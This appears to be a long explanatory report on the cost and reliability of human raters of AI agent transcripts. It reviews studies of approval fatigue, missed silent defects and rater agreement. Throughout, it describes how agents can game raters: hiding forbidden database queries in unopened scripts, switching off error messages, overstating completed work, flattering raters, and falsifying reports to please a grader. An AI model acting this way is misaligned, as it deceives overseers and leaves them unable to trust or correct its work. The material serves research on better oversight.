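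Written critiques made a large difference. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a reward model on marks alone, using as many ratings as their largest schedule provided, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. A reward model trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both. A mark of 61 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, so a model may attribute it to something irrelevant, such as length. But the models trained on critiques also wrote their own critique before scoring, which might explain some of their robustness.

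Asking raters to give reasons may add little to the cost of rating transcripts. A rater who has found the database login at step 14 needs only another minute to write down which instruction it broke. TRAIL's 30 to 40 minutes already included writing down the evidence for each error.

The savings are less certain to carry over. When the AI model that stood in for the human expert marked the same story repeatedly, its marks varied by only 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton ran each method once or twice on two tasks. The outputs were about 1,000 words long and contained everything the expert needed, while in a novel-length transcript the one relevant line can be hard to find or missing. Neither task involved a rare, serious fault in otherwise good work.

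### Rating one run in a hundred

A developer can also rate a random fraction $q$ of runs and use only those ratings, without a reward model. If a rated run with reward $r$ counts as $r/q$ and an unrated run counts as zero, each run still contributes its true reward on average. With $q$ = 1%, 100,000 runs need 1,000 ratings, which take 500 hours and cost $10,000 at the lower wage.

Rating only a sample of runs makes the estimate noisier. Suppose raters would approve 90% of runs and the developer wants to estimate that rate from a batch of 1,000. Rating all of them gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Rating about ten and multiplying the number of approvals by 100 gives a standard error of 30 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

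Much of this noise is avoidable. The developer can start from a prediction $m$ for every run and use the audits only to correct it:

$$\hat r = m + \frac{I}{q}(r - m)$$

where $I$ is 1 for a rated run and 0 otherwise. The average stays right even if the predictions are bad. Predicting 0.9 for every run brings the error down to 9.5 points, the same as from simply averaging ten ratings. If $m$ comes from a reward model that wrongly predicts the verdict in 1% of runs, the error drops to 3.3 points. Audits and reward models therefore work better together than either does alone, although "right" here still means what the raters would have said.

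The noise is a bigger problem in training. Ye and Benton updated the story-writing policy after every 64 outputs, and at $q$ = 1% more than half of such batches would contain no rating at all. When an audit does catch a violation, the penalty is multiplied by 100. Ye and Benton, like Asghari and colleagues, cap the size of each update to keep training stable. A cap would reduce these rare, heavy penalties, so the average would no longer be correct.

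### When seeing a reward has a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees every reward without penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that receives a reward for every action but sees that reward only if it accepts a penalty.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is how much less reward it gets, after fees, than it would by always picking the best option. Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case regret grows like $n^{2/3}$ instead of the usual $n^{1/2}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The difference comes from nearly equal options. An ordinary agent loses almost nothing by trying both, but an agent that pays for information owes the full fee each time.

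The best plan in this setting is to pay for ratings for a while and then stop permanently, because an agent that has stopped learns nothing new and has fewer rounds left in which to use any further knowledge. This advice depends on a fixed set of options whose rewards never change. A policy in training keeps finding new ways to behave, so ending the ratings leads to over-optimisation.

Another of their results, more useful for transcripts, is that information is worth getting only if it could change a decision. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a player gains nothing by learning what that position is worth. Likewise, if every run of the billing agent begins by listing the files, nobody needs to pay for a rating of that step. This saving isn't always possible. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a test world in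 which every later reward bears on the first choice, so the agent should request them all.

Letting the agent decide whether to pay for a rating would be unwise. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further off, but it sees a coin's value only if it first presses a button that carries a penalty. A standard way to make agents explore is to have them assume that anything unknown is highly rewarding. An agent that does this assumes both coins are highly rewarding, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button.

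*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards pass through a monitor that may withhold them. For example, when a human supervisor leaves the room, the task stays the same but the agent stops getting feedback. If even one reward can never be observed, no amount of experience guarantees the best policy. The paper's algorithm first explores to observe every reward it can, then treats the rest as having the lowest possible value.

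Buying more ratings of the same transcripts cannot help when the billing agent hides its query inside a script that the transcript names but does not show. A developer could treat every unreadable script as a violation, as Kazemipour and colleagues do, which would make the agent safer but also penalize it for harmless scripts. Better logging would be a cheaper remedy.

### Violations too rare to meet

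Measuring average quality takes fewer ratings than detecting rare misconduct. If a policy commits a violation in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen runs contain no violations is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% once $n$ reaches about $3/p$. So a developer who finds no violations in $n$ rated runs can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$.

Ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 transcripts with no violations, which cost $300,000 to rate at $20 an hour and $1.5 million at $100. If raters find one violation, they need about 47,000 transcripts. The OSReward raters found one clear violation in 440 successful runs, so by the same reasoning they could rule out only rates above about 1.1%.

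The calculation assumes that raters notice every violation. If they miss 60%, as in the billing example, the developer needs 75,000 transcripts in which raters find no violations. The result also holds only for the policy that produced the transcripts, on tasks like those in the sample, so the developer needs a new sample after any further training.

A reward model needs examples of what to penalise. If violations occur once in 1,000 runs, collecting 100 of them takes about 100,000 random readings. Reading suspicious runs more often reduces that number. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs and catches 90 of the 100 violations. Raters who read every flagged run and a random 1% of the others would find those 90 in fewer than 2,000 readings. Each verdict from the unflagged group counts 100 times to represent the runs not read, so the estimated number of violations still averages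 100. But only about one in ten such samples would contain any of the 10 violations the filter missed.

### Money, expertise and waiting

The table assumes that the savings Ye and Benton reported on stories also hold for the 100,000 transcripts, which hasn't been tested. Every row assumes 30 minutes per transcript.

| Purpose | Transcripts | Hours | At $20 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the possible gain | 2,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
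| About 80% of the gain | 5,000 | 2,500 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| All of the gain | 33,000 | 16,500 | $330,000 | $1.65 million |
| Ruling out 1 violation in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| A verdict on every run | 100,000 | 50,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

A company that spends $100 million on a training run could afford any of these sums, but most would be too much for a university group. For large developers, qualified raters' time is probably scarcer than money, and a shortage of these raters causes delays.

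The delay depends on how often training needs new ratings. Ye and Benton's lightest schedule for stories used 1,500 ratings per update. At 30 minutes each, a hundred general raters could finish those in a working day, but ten specialists would need nearly two weeks. Asghari and colleagues' method updates after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 comparisons take 313 updates. Comparing two transcripts takes an hour, so even with 64 raters on call day and night, training would wait 13 days in total. Krueger and colleagues assumed that rewards arrive immediately, but noted that keeping a person on call is costly and that instant ratings are impossible when the agent works much faster than its rater.

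Long transcripts make ratings much more expensive and slower to collect. If each transcript takes six hours to rate, the 1,500 verdicts for one update cost $900,000 at the specialist's wage. A large developer could still pay that, but ten specialists would need more than five months to deliver the verdicts.

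## How well do people spot unsafe actions in a transcript?

A developer who pays for 30,000 readings to rule out a rare violation also needs to know how many violations the readers miss. The baseline is how well people do before anyone trains a model to win their approval, since such training can make their errors more common. Most published studies measure related tasks, not safety rating itself. Their participants approved an agent's commands as they came up, checked the code it wrote, judged its answers, or looked for the step where a failed run went wrong.

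### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people use these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a language model classifies each command as safe or unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

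People also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue. By the later prompts, testers refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than people in ordinary use refuse commands of any kind, which is 3% of the time. That low refusal rate in ordinary use isn't a mistake in itself, since most commands are harmless.

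Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and invite more thought. However, a user may reject a plan because they want something else, so this figure is weak evidence of how well people notice danger.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It says the change makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. It doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that a previous version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless.

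A second comparison used real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Approving commands live also differs from rating transcripts afterwards. A developer in the middle of a project wants the agent to carry on and sees one command at a time, while a paid rater has been asked to look for unsafe actions, can see what happened next, and can reread earlier steps. These differences should help raters catch more. But raters are reading about somebody else's project, most of what they read is harmless, and they may do it for hours. The drop from 17% to 5% is a good reason to keep rating shifts short.

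The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while many real violations look like ordinary work. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, much as the billing agent did. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the company's earlier classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Human raters face the same difficulty, because they have to know what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it did.

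### Passing checks and confident mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and more ways to check. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that automatic checks exposed, and in two it had a silent defect that those checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

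In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the study required, so laziness alone doesn't explain the failures. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

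Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying missed defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures (79%), and average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. They probably based their confidence on plausible code and passing checks, which a silent defect doesn't affect. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the tests and checks had passed. Some experienced programmers do this at work too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and found that some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code.

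Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although the repair itself presumably took some of the extra time. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness also helped a little, mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. A developer deciding which verdicts to trust would therefore learn more by asking raters what they checked than how sure they are.

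Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their results. The increase may be due to feedback or to practice.

An obvious error seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

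Participants were looking for planted bugs in short programs, not unauthorised acts in long transcripts. They also had a clear specification to check against and could run the code, which a rater with only a transcript cannot do.

### Watching an agent use a computer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps in text and screenshots. In a first study with 12 people, one task was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three of the six participants who reviewed those runs noticed.

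A second study, also with 12 people, tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Reviewers recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

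The researchers then built the checklist into the full log and compared it with the ordinary log in a controlled study. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of them with wrong answers, and had about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the checklist display. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from two fewer rejections of correct answers. When reviewers accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the checklist display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green tick marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its log to have met it, even if the claim was false.

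Deceptive websites test something closer to safety, because an agent can finish its task and still give away a user's data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design. Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent by watching recordings, and they could skip a recording if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

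People who watched Operator avoided the trap more often than people working alone on ten of the sixteen sites, equally often on four, and less often on two. Operator itself may account for some of this advantage, because it avoided eleven of the traps when it worked without supervision earlier in the study. On the other five sites it stopped to ask for confirmation, so these are the best test of the human overseer.

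| Deceptive design | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent | 46% | 82% |
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Overseers avoided an average of 54% of these traps, and people working alone avoided 33%. Each figure in the table comes from only about eleven people. Overseers often made the right decision without seeing the trap. Many stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Overseers reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

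Tang and colleagues attribute this to narrowed attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. Transcripts probably encourage the same habit, because they follow the steps the agent took. A rater may check each step without asking what else the agent should have looked at.

### How often do raters agree?

Researchers can measure raters' accuracy only when they know the right answer, as they do with a planted defect. Otherwise they often measure how much raters agree.

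In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer-science graduate students read failed agent runs averaging 156 steps. For each run, they named the role responsible (such as the planner or the agent that booked hotels) and the earliest decisive mistake that was never repaired. Each reading typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Across 310 pairs of independent readings, the two students named the same role in 66.1% and exactly the same step in 40.3%.

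When the students disagreed about the step, they rarely chose steps close together. In 38.1% of all pairs, the two answers were more than 20 steps apart. When the students blamed different roles, the median gap was 42 steps, so they probably had different explanations of the failure. These students already knew that the run had failed, whereas a safety rater doesn't know whether a transcript contains an unsafe action.

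Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement for their 1,184 failed coding runs. Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label.

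Their procedure explains at least part of the difference. Both annotators reviewed the same model-written draft, so any error they both accepted counted as agreement. The students in the LongRCA project also had AI summaries, but these described what had happened and did not identify the cause of the failure. The LongRCA runs were also nearly four times as long on average, which left more steps to choose from.

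Simpler questions also produce more agreement. The three OSReward students, who judged only success or failure, disagreed on a quarter of the transcripts, so two of them agreed about 83% of the time on average.

Agreement on safety verdicts can be high simply because violations are rare. Two raters who each approve 95% of transcripts at random will agree on 90.5% of them. If real raters with the same approval rate agreed on 93%, kappa would be only 0.26. Even a high kappa doesn't show that raters are accurate, because they can make the same mistakes. If a billing agent hides its database query in a script and neither rater opens scripts, both will miss the violation.

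### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The effect of mistakes on training depends on how far apart the average ratings of safe and unsafe runs remain. If raters wrongly reject a share $f$ of safe runs and wrongly approve a share $m$ of unsafe ones, the difference is

$$\text{gap} = (1 - f) - m$$

Perfect raters approve every safe run and no unsafe ones, so the gap between the two approval rates is 1. Raters who are wrong 30% of the time in both directions approve 70% of safe runs and 30% of unsafe ones, a gap of 0.4. If their errors are random, about 24 ratings of each kind of run are enough to make that gap three times its standard error. At an error rate of 45%, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and reaching the same certainty takes about 450 ratings of each kind. Random errors therefore make training more expensive, but raters still approve safe runs more often on average.

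The earlier billing agent example shows why the type of error matters even when the error rate is the same. Using the forbidden database raised the agent's success rate from 50% to 90%, and raters who missed 60% of the logins approved 54% of the runs that used it.

Suppose first that these misses are random, so each rater has a 60% chance of overlooking a login. The developer could have two people read each transcript and reject the run if either notices the login. Both would miss it 36% of the time, so the approval rate for forbidden runs would fall from 54% to 32%. The rate for clean runs would stay at 50%, so training would push the agent away from the database. Rating more runs with one reader each would only measure the 54% more precisely. Using two readers doubles the reading, and would also increase false alarms if raters sometimes imagined violations.

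Now suppose that 60% of the forbidden runs hide the query in a script that no rater opens, while the other 40% log in openly and every rater notices. The average miss rate is still 60%, and raters still approve 54% of forbidden runs. But adding more raters no longer helps, because they all miss the same runs. A reward model can also learn to distinguish the two kinds of run, since raters approve 90% of runs with hidden queries, 50% of clean runs, and none with open logins. Training will then teach the agent to hide forbidden queries in scripts.

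Real raters' errors seem to be a mixture of both kinds. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of silent defects resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, with about a dozen attempts at each. If three people with those success rates worked independently, all three would fail on the hardest defect 78% of the time and on the easiest less than 2% of the time, an average of 40%. If the two defects were equally hard, with the same average success rate, all three people would fail only 20% of the time. Extra raters therefore help least with the defects that most people miss.

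The Claude Code experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. By these figures, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

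## How can an AI earn good ratings without tampering?

Raters' blind spots matter more once a model trains on their ratings. If the billing agent learns to put its forbidden queries in scripts that nobody opens, raters approve a larger share of its bad runs, even though they are as careful as before.

### Trial and error is enough

An agent can learn to do this without wanting to or understanding it. Its behaviour varies from run to run, partly by chance, and reinforcement learning makes whatever came before a high reward more likely. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs switch off error messages, and those runs earn an average rating of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6. Under a simple training rule, each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by $e$ raised to its rating advantage. The odds of switching off error messages then grow by 22% a round ($e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$), and after 23 rounds about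 half of all runs do it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent knows about its raters. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object could have learned to do so in the same way.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical theory of this process and deliberately defines deception without reference to intent. Co-author Scott Emmons discussed that choice with Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. They imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door and an owner who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the house. If this happens once, it is an accident. But if the owner's mistake earns the robot a good rating, training can produce a robot that opens refrigerators instead of cleaning, and Emmons is willing to call that deception.

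Some models may also act on beliefs about how they are graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning in the lineage of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained copies of each to believe either that the grader rewards finished tasks while the company's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The belief had a small effect on how often the early version falsified them and a much larger effect on the late version. A model that acts on such beliefs could look for ways to please a grader in situations it never met in training, which trial and error alone doesn't explain.

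### Looking better than the work

An agent can hide harm from the rater. Emmons gives the example of a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the furniture. The billing agent does the same when it puts its database query in a script and the transcript shows only the script's name.

An AI can also overstate its success. An agent that has to check 200 supplier addresses might check 150 and announce that the list is ready. A rater who doesn't recount will give it full marks. No sentence in the report has to be false, since the agent can mention the addresses it corrected and leave out the ones it never opened.

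Complexity can also make mistakes harder for raters to find. If an agent fixes a small bug by changing ten lines, a competent rater can find a mistake within minutes, but if it rewrites 3,000 lines, the rater may find nothing wrong and approve the run for that reason. Training then favours large rewrites, even if they contain more mistakes.

Sometimes an agent earns good ratings just by doing well on whatever raters usually check, without hiding anything. Suppose the raters of a travel-booking agent always look at prices and dates but rarely at visa rules. Training will improve the agent's choice of prices and dates, but its visa mistakes will barely lower its ratings.

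Finally, an agent can influence how the rater judges actions the rater can see. It might praise the user's plan before carrying it out badly, or explain confidently why it had to exceed its instructions. The rater has all the relevant facts and approves anyway. More complete logs would expose the hidden database query but wouldn't make a flattered rater stricter. Varying what raters check would help with the visa rules but not with a 3,000-line rewrite.

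### The border with tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the reward process. An agent can tamper with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a reward, for example by rewriting its grading code. It can also tamper with the information that the function receives, for example by doctoring a log. The paper describes design principles meant to ensure that an agent has no reason to do either in pursuit of its goal.

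Tampering with information is hard to separate from gaming. An agent that deletes an error message from a finished log has tampered with the log. The rater would see the same log if the agent had run the command with error messages switched off, but then the agent wouldn't have altered any record, because the error was never recorded.

A developer can protect finished logs by denying the agent permission to change them. But the agent has to choose its own commands to do its job, so it can still switch off error messages before they reach the log. Banning this would also catch many harmless runs, because programmers often switch off messages for good reasons. A separate recorder that notes whether each command succeeded would work better. The agent could then hide a failure only by attacking the recorder, which is plainly tampering.

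Persuasion also blurs the border between gaming and tampering. An agent that flatters a rater into one generous verdict is gaming the rating. But if agents' explanations gradually convince raters that unauthorised logins are normal, they have changed the standard that raters use to turn information into a reward. This resembles tampering with the reward function, but a security audit would find no altered files or permissions.

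### What a silent log is worth

A small example shows how hiding errors can raise a rating. An agent succeeds at a task in 60% of runs. Each success appears in the log and earns a rating of 1, and each failure prints an error and earns 0. The average rating is 0.6, which matches the agent's success rate.

Now the agent switches off error messages. Successful runs look the same as before, but failed runs leave a log with no result. The rater gives such a run a 50% chance of having succeeded and rates it 0.5. The average rating rises to 0.8 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), although the agent fails just as often as before.

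The rater's 50% estimate may once have been accurate. Perhaps silent logs were rare before training, and half came from successful runs whose confirmation message was lost. Training then produced many more silent logs, nearly all from failures, so the estimate was no longer accurate.

If the rater knows that silence means failure, silent runs earn 0, the average falls back to 0.6, and hiding errors gains the agent nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the average rating equals the true average for every policy if raters know the agent's policy and environment exactly and draw perfect conclusions from what they see. They consider these conditions unrealistic, and meeting them would be especially hard during training, when the policy keeps changing.

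Even a rough estimate of how often silent runs succeed helps the rater. If the rater gives silent runs a chance $b$ of success, hiding errors adds $0.4b$ to the average rating. Investigators could estimate the true success rate by examining some silent runs in full. If 30 randomly chosen ones all turn out to be failures, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of silent runs are successes. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would then reduce the gain from hiding errors from 0.2 to 0.04. Thirty investigations take far less work than investigating every run, though the developer would have to repeat them as the policy changes.

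The developer has to penalise hiding failures enough that the agent doesn't gain from it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a system in which a monitor reads the whole run and a verifier checks the monitor's accusations. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, deception no longer benefits the agent if the average penalty for it exceeds the advantage it brings. In their small example, that advantage is 0.2, and 40% of runs contain a hidden failure. By the same reasoning, if a monitor caught only one in five of those failures, the penalty for each catch would have to be more than 2.5 points (0.4 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.2).

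### The return a rater believes in

Lang and colleagues extend this reasoning to any task. Let $s$ be everything that happens in a run, $G(s)$ the run's true return (its total true reward), and $O(s)$ the part the rater observes. After seeing $O(s)$, the rater gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ and values the run at its expected return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

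When raters compare two runs, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these believed returns as the scores. Ordinary RLHF ignores the rater's uncertainty and fits the reward model as if the rater had seen all of $s$. If the same events always produce the same log, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ rather than $G$, up to an added constant, even with unlimited comparisons. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a framework where raters form beliefs about the relevant features of a run.

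Averaging over all the runs of a policy $\pi$ gives its true performance $J(\pi)$ and its apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. The rater can overestimate or underestimate any single run, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar marks the average of either error over a policy's runs. The definitions compare a policy $\pi$ with the truly best policy, $\pi^*$:

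- Deceptive inflation means $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The rater overestimates the agent by more than they would overestimate the best policy, and the agent looks better than the best policy would.
- Overjustification means $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The rater underestimates the agent by less, but the agent actually performs worse.

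Hiding errors in the small example is deceptive inflation because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.2, which also raises the rating. Emmons illustrates overjustification with a child who really is cleaning but keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents will notice. This gives them a more accurate idea of how hard he is working, but the detours slow him down and interrupt their TV watching.

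The paper's main theorem is that if the policy with the highest apparent performance isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't have the highest apparent performance, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Moving from the best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if the rater overestimates more or underestimates less.

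### Installing software for a suspicious rater

In the paper's main example, an agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run general calculations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ points because people dislike it. If the rater sees in the log that the drivers were installed but finds nothing about CUDA, they can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

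The table uses the paper's formulas with $r = 1$. Suspicion is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a silent log.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does | True average | Believed at 50% suspicion | Believed at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
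| 10% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent should try to install it and show any errors. But a rater with 50% suspicion gives the best ratings to an agent that hides errors, overestimating it by 1.5 points on average. At 90% suspicion, showing errors earns higher ratings. The change happens at a suspicion of $5/(5+r)$, or 83% here, where the rater considers a silent log as bad as a visible failure. The value of $r$ is higher when raters condemn hidden failures more strongly, so less suspicion is needed. At $r = 5$, for example, the threshold is 50%.

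When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. At 50% suspicion, training again favours hiding errors. At 90%, it favours a visible attempt that fails nine times in ten, because stopping looks too much like a hidden failure. This overjustification lowers true reward by 3.5 points.

In this case, the agent won't learn to stop after installing the drivers, however suspicious the raters are. If it makes a further attempt and hides the errors, the log shows either a success or the same silence as stopping, so the attempt never looks worse to the rater than stopping. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace one bad policy with another.

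Some overjustification may still be worth accepting. Filan pointed out to Emmons that someone worried about misbehaviour might welcome an agent that makes an effort to show what it is doing. Emmons agreed that the loss could be seen as what one gives up to be cautious. In the table, though, the agent gives the suspicious rater an honest record of an installation it should never have attempted.

### When the ratings still contain the answer

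The developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Emmons gives the extreme case of a broken screen that swaps red and blue. If a rater using it prefers the blue option, a developer who knows about the fault can work out that the rater wants the red one.

Lang and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly what the rater believes after seeing any log. Each log's believed return is then a weighted average of the true returns of the runs that could have produced it, with known weights. The developer has to work backwards from these averages to the rewards. In the paper's notation, this gives a unique answer, up to an added constant, exactly when

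$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

$\mathbf{B}$ is the table of the rater's beliefs, and $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of the situations in a run to give its return. The condition requires that any change to the rewards that affects some run's return also affects some log's believed return. No number of ratings can reveal a change that affects returns but no believed returns.

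The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the developer can infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. If the rater considers both equally likely and the average is 11, the true values could be 11 and 11, or 21 with messages off and 1 with messages on. Training on the second pair would teach the agent to switch off error messages, even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

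In the paper's second example, a developer who knows the rater's beliefs can recover the right rewards. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, but the agent can choose a detailed log that the rater would rather not read. In one version, NumPy installs half the time and the detailed log carries a 1-point penalty. If the rater thinks the probability that silence means success is above 30%, ordinary RLHF favours an agent that skips NumPy and lets the rater assume it was installed. Below 30%, it favours the detailed log. It never favours the best policy, which is to install NumPy quietly. The developer can work out the value of skipping NumPy from the other logs, then use the silent log's average to find the value of a quiet success.

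Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF didn't. They attribute one of these successes, a CUDA case, to luck, because their theory predicted that the ratings wouldn't determine the answer. The problems had only a handful of situations and involved no people or language models.

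If the condition holds, the developer doesn't need to know the rater's beliefs perfectly, because small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But an agent's run can unfold in more ways than anyone could list, raters differ, and nobody knows what each rater would conclude from every possible log. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about whole sequences of events, and suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to the raters.

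### How much depends on the rater

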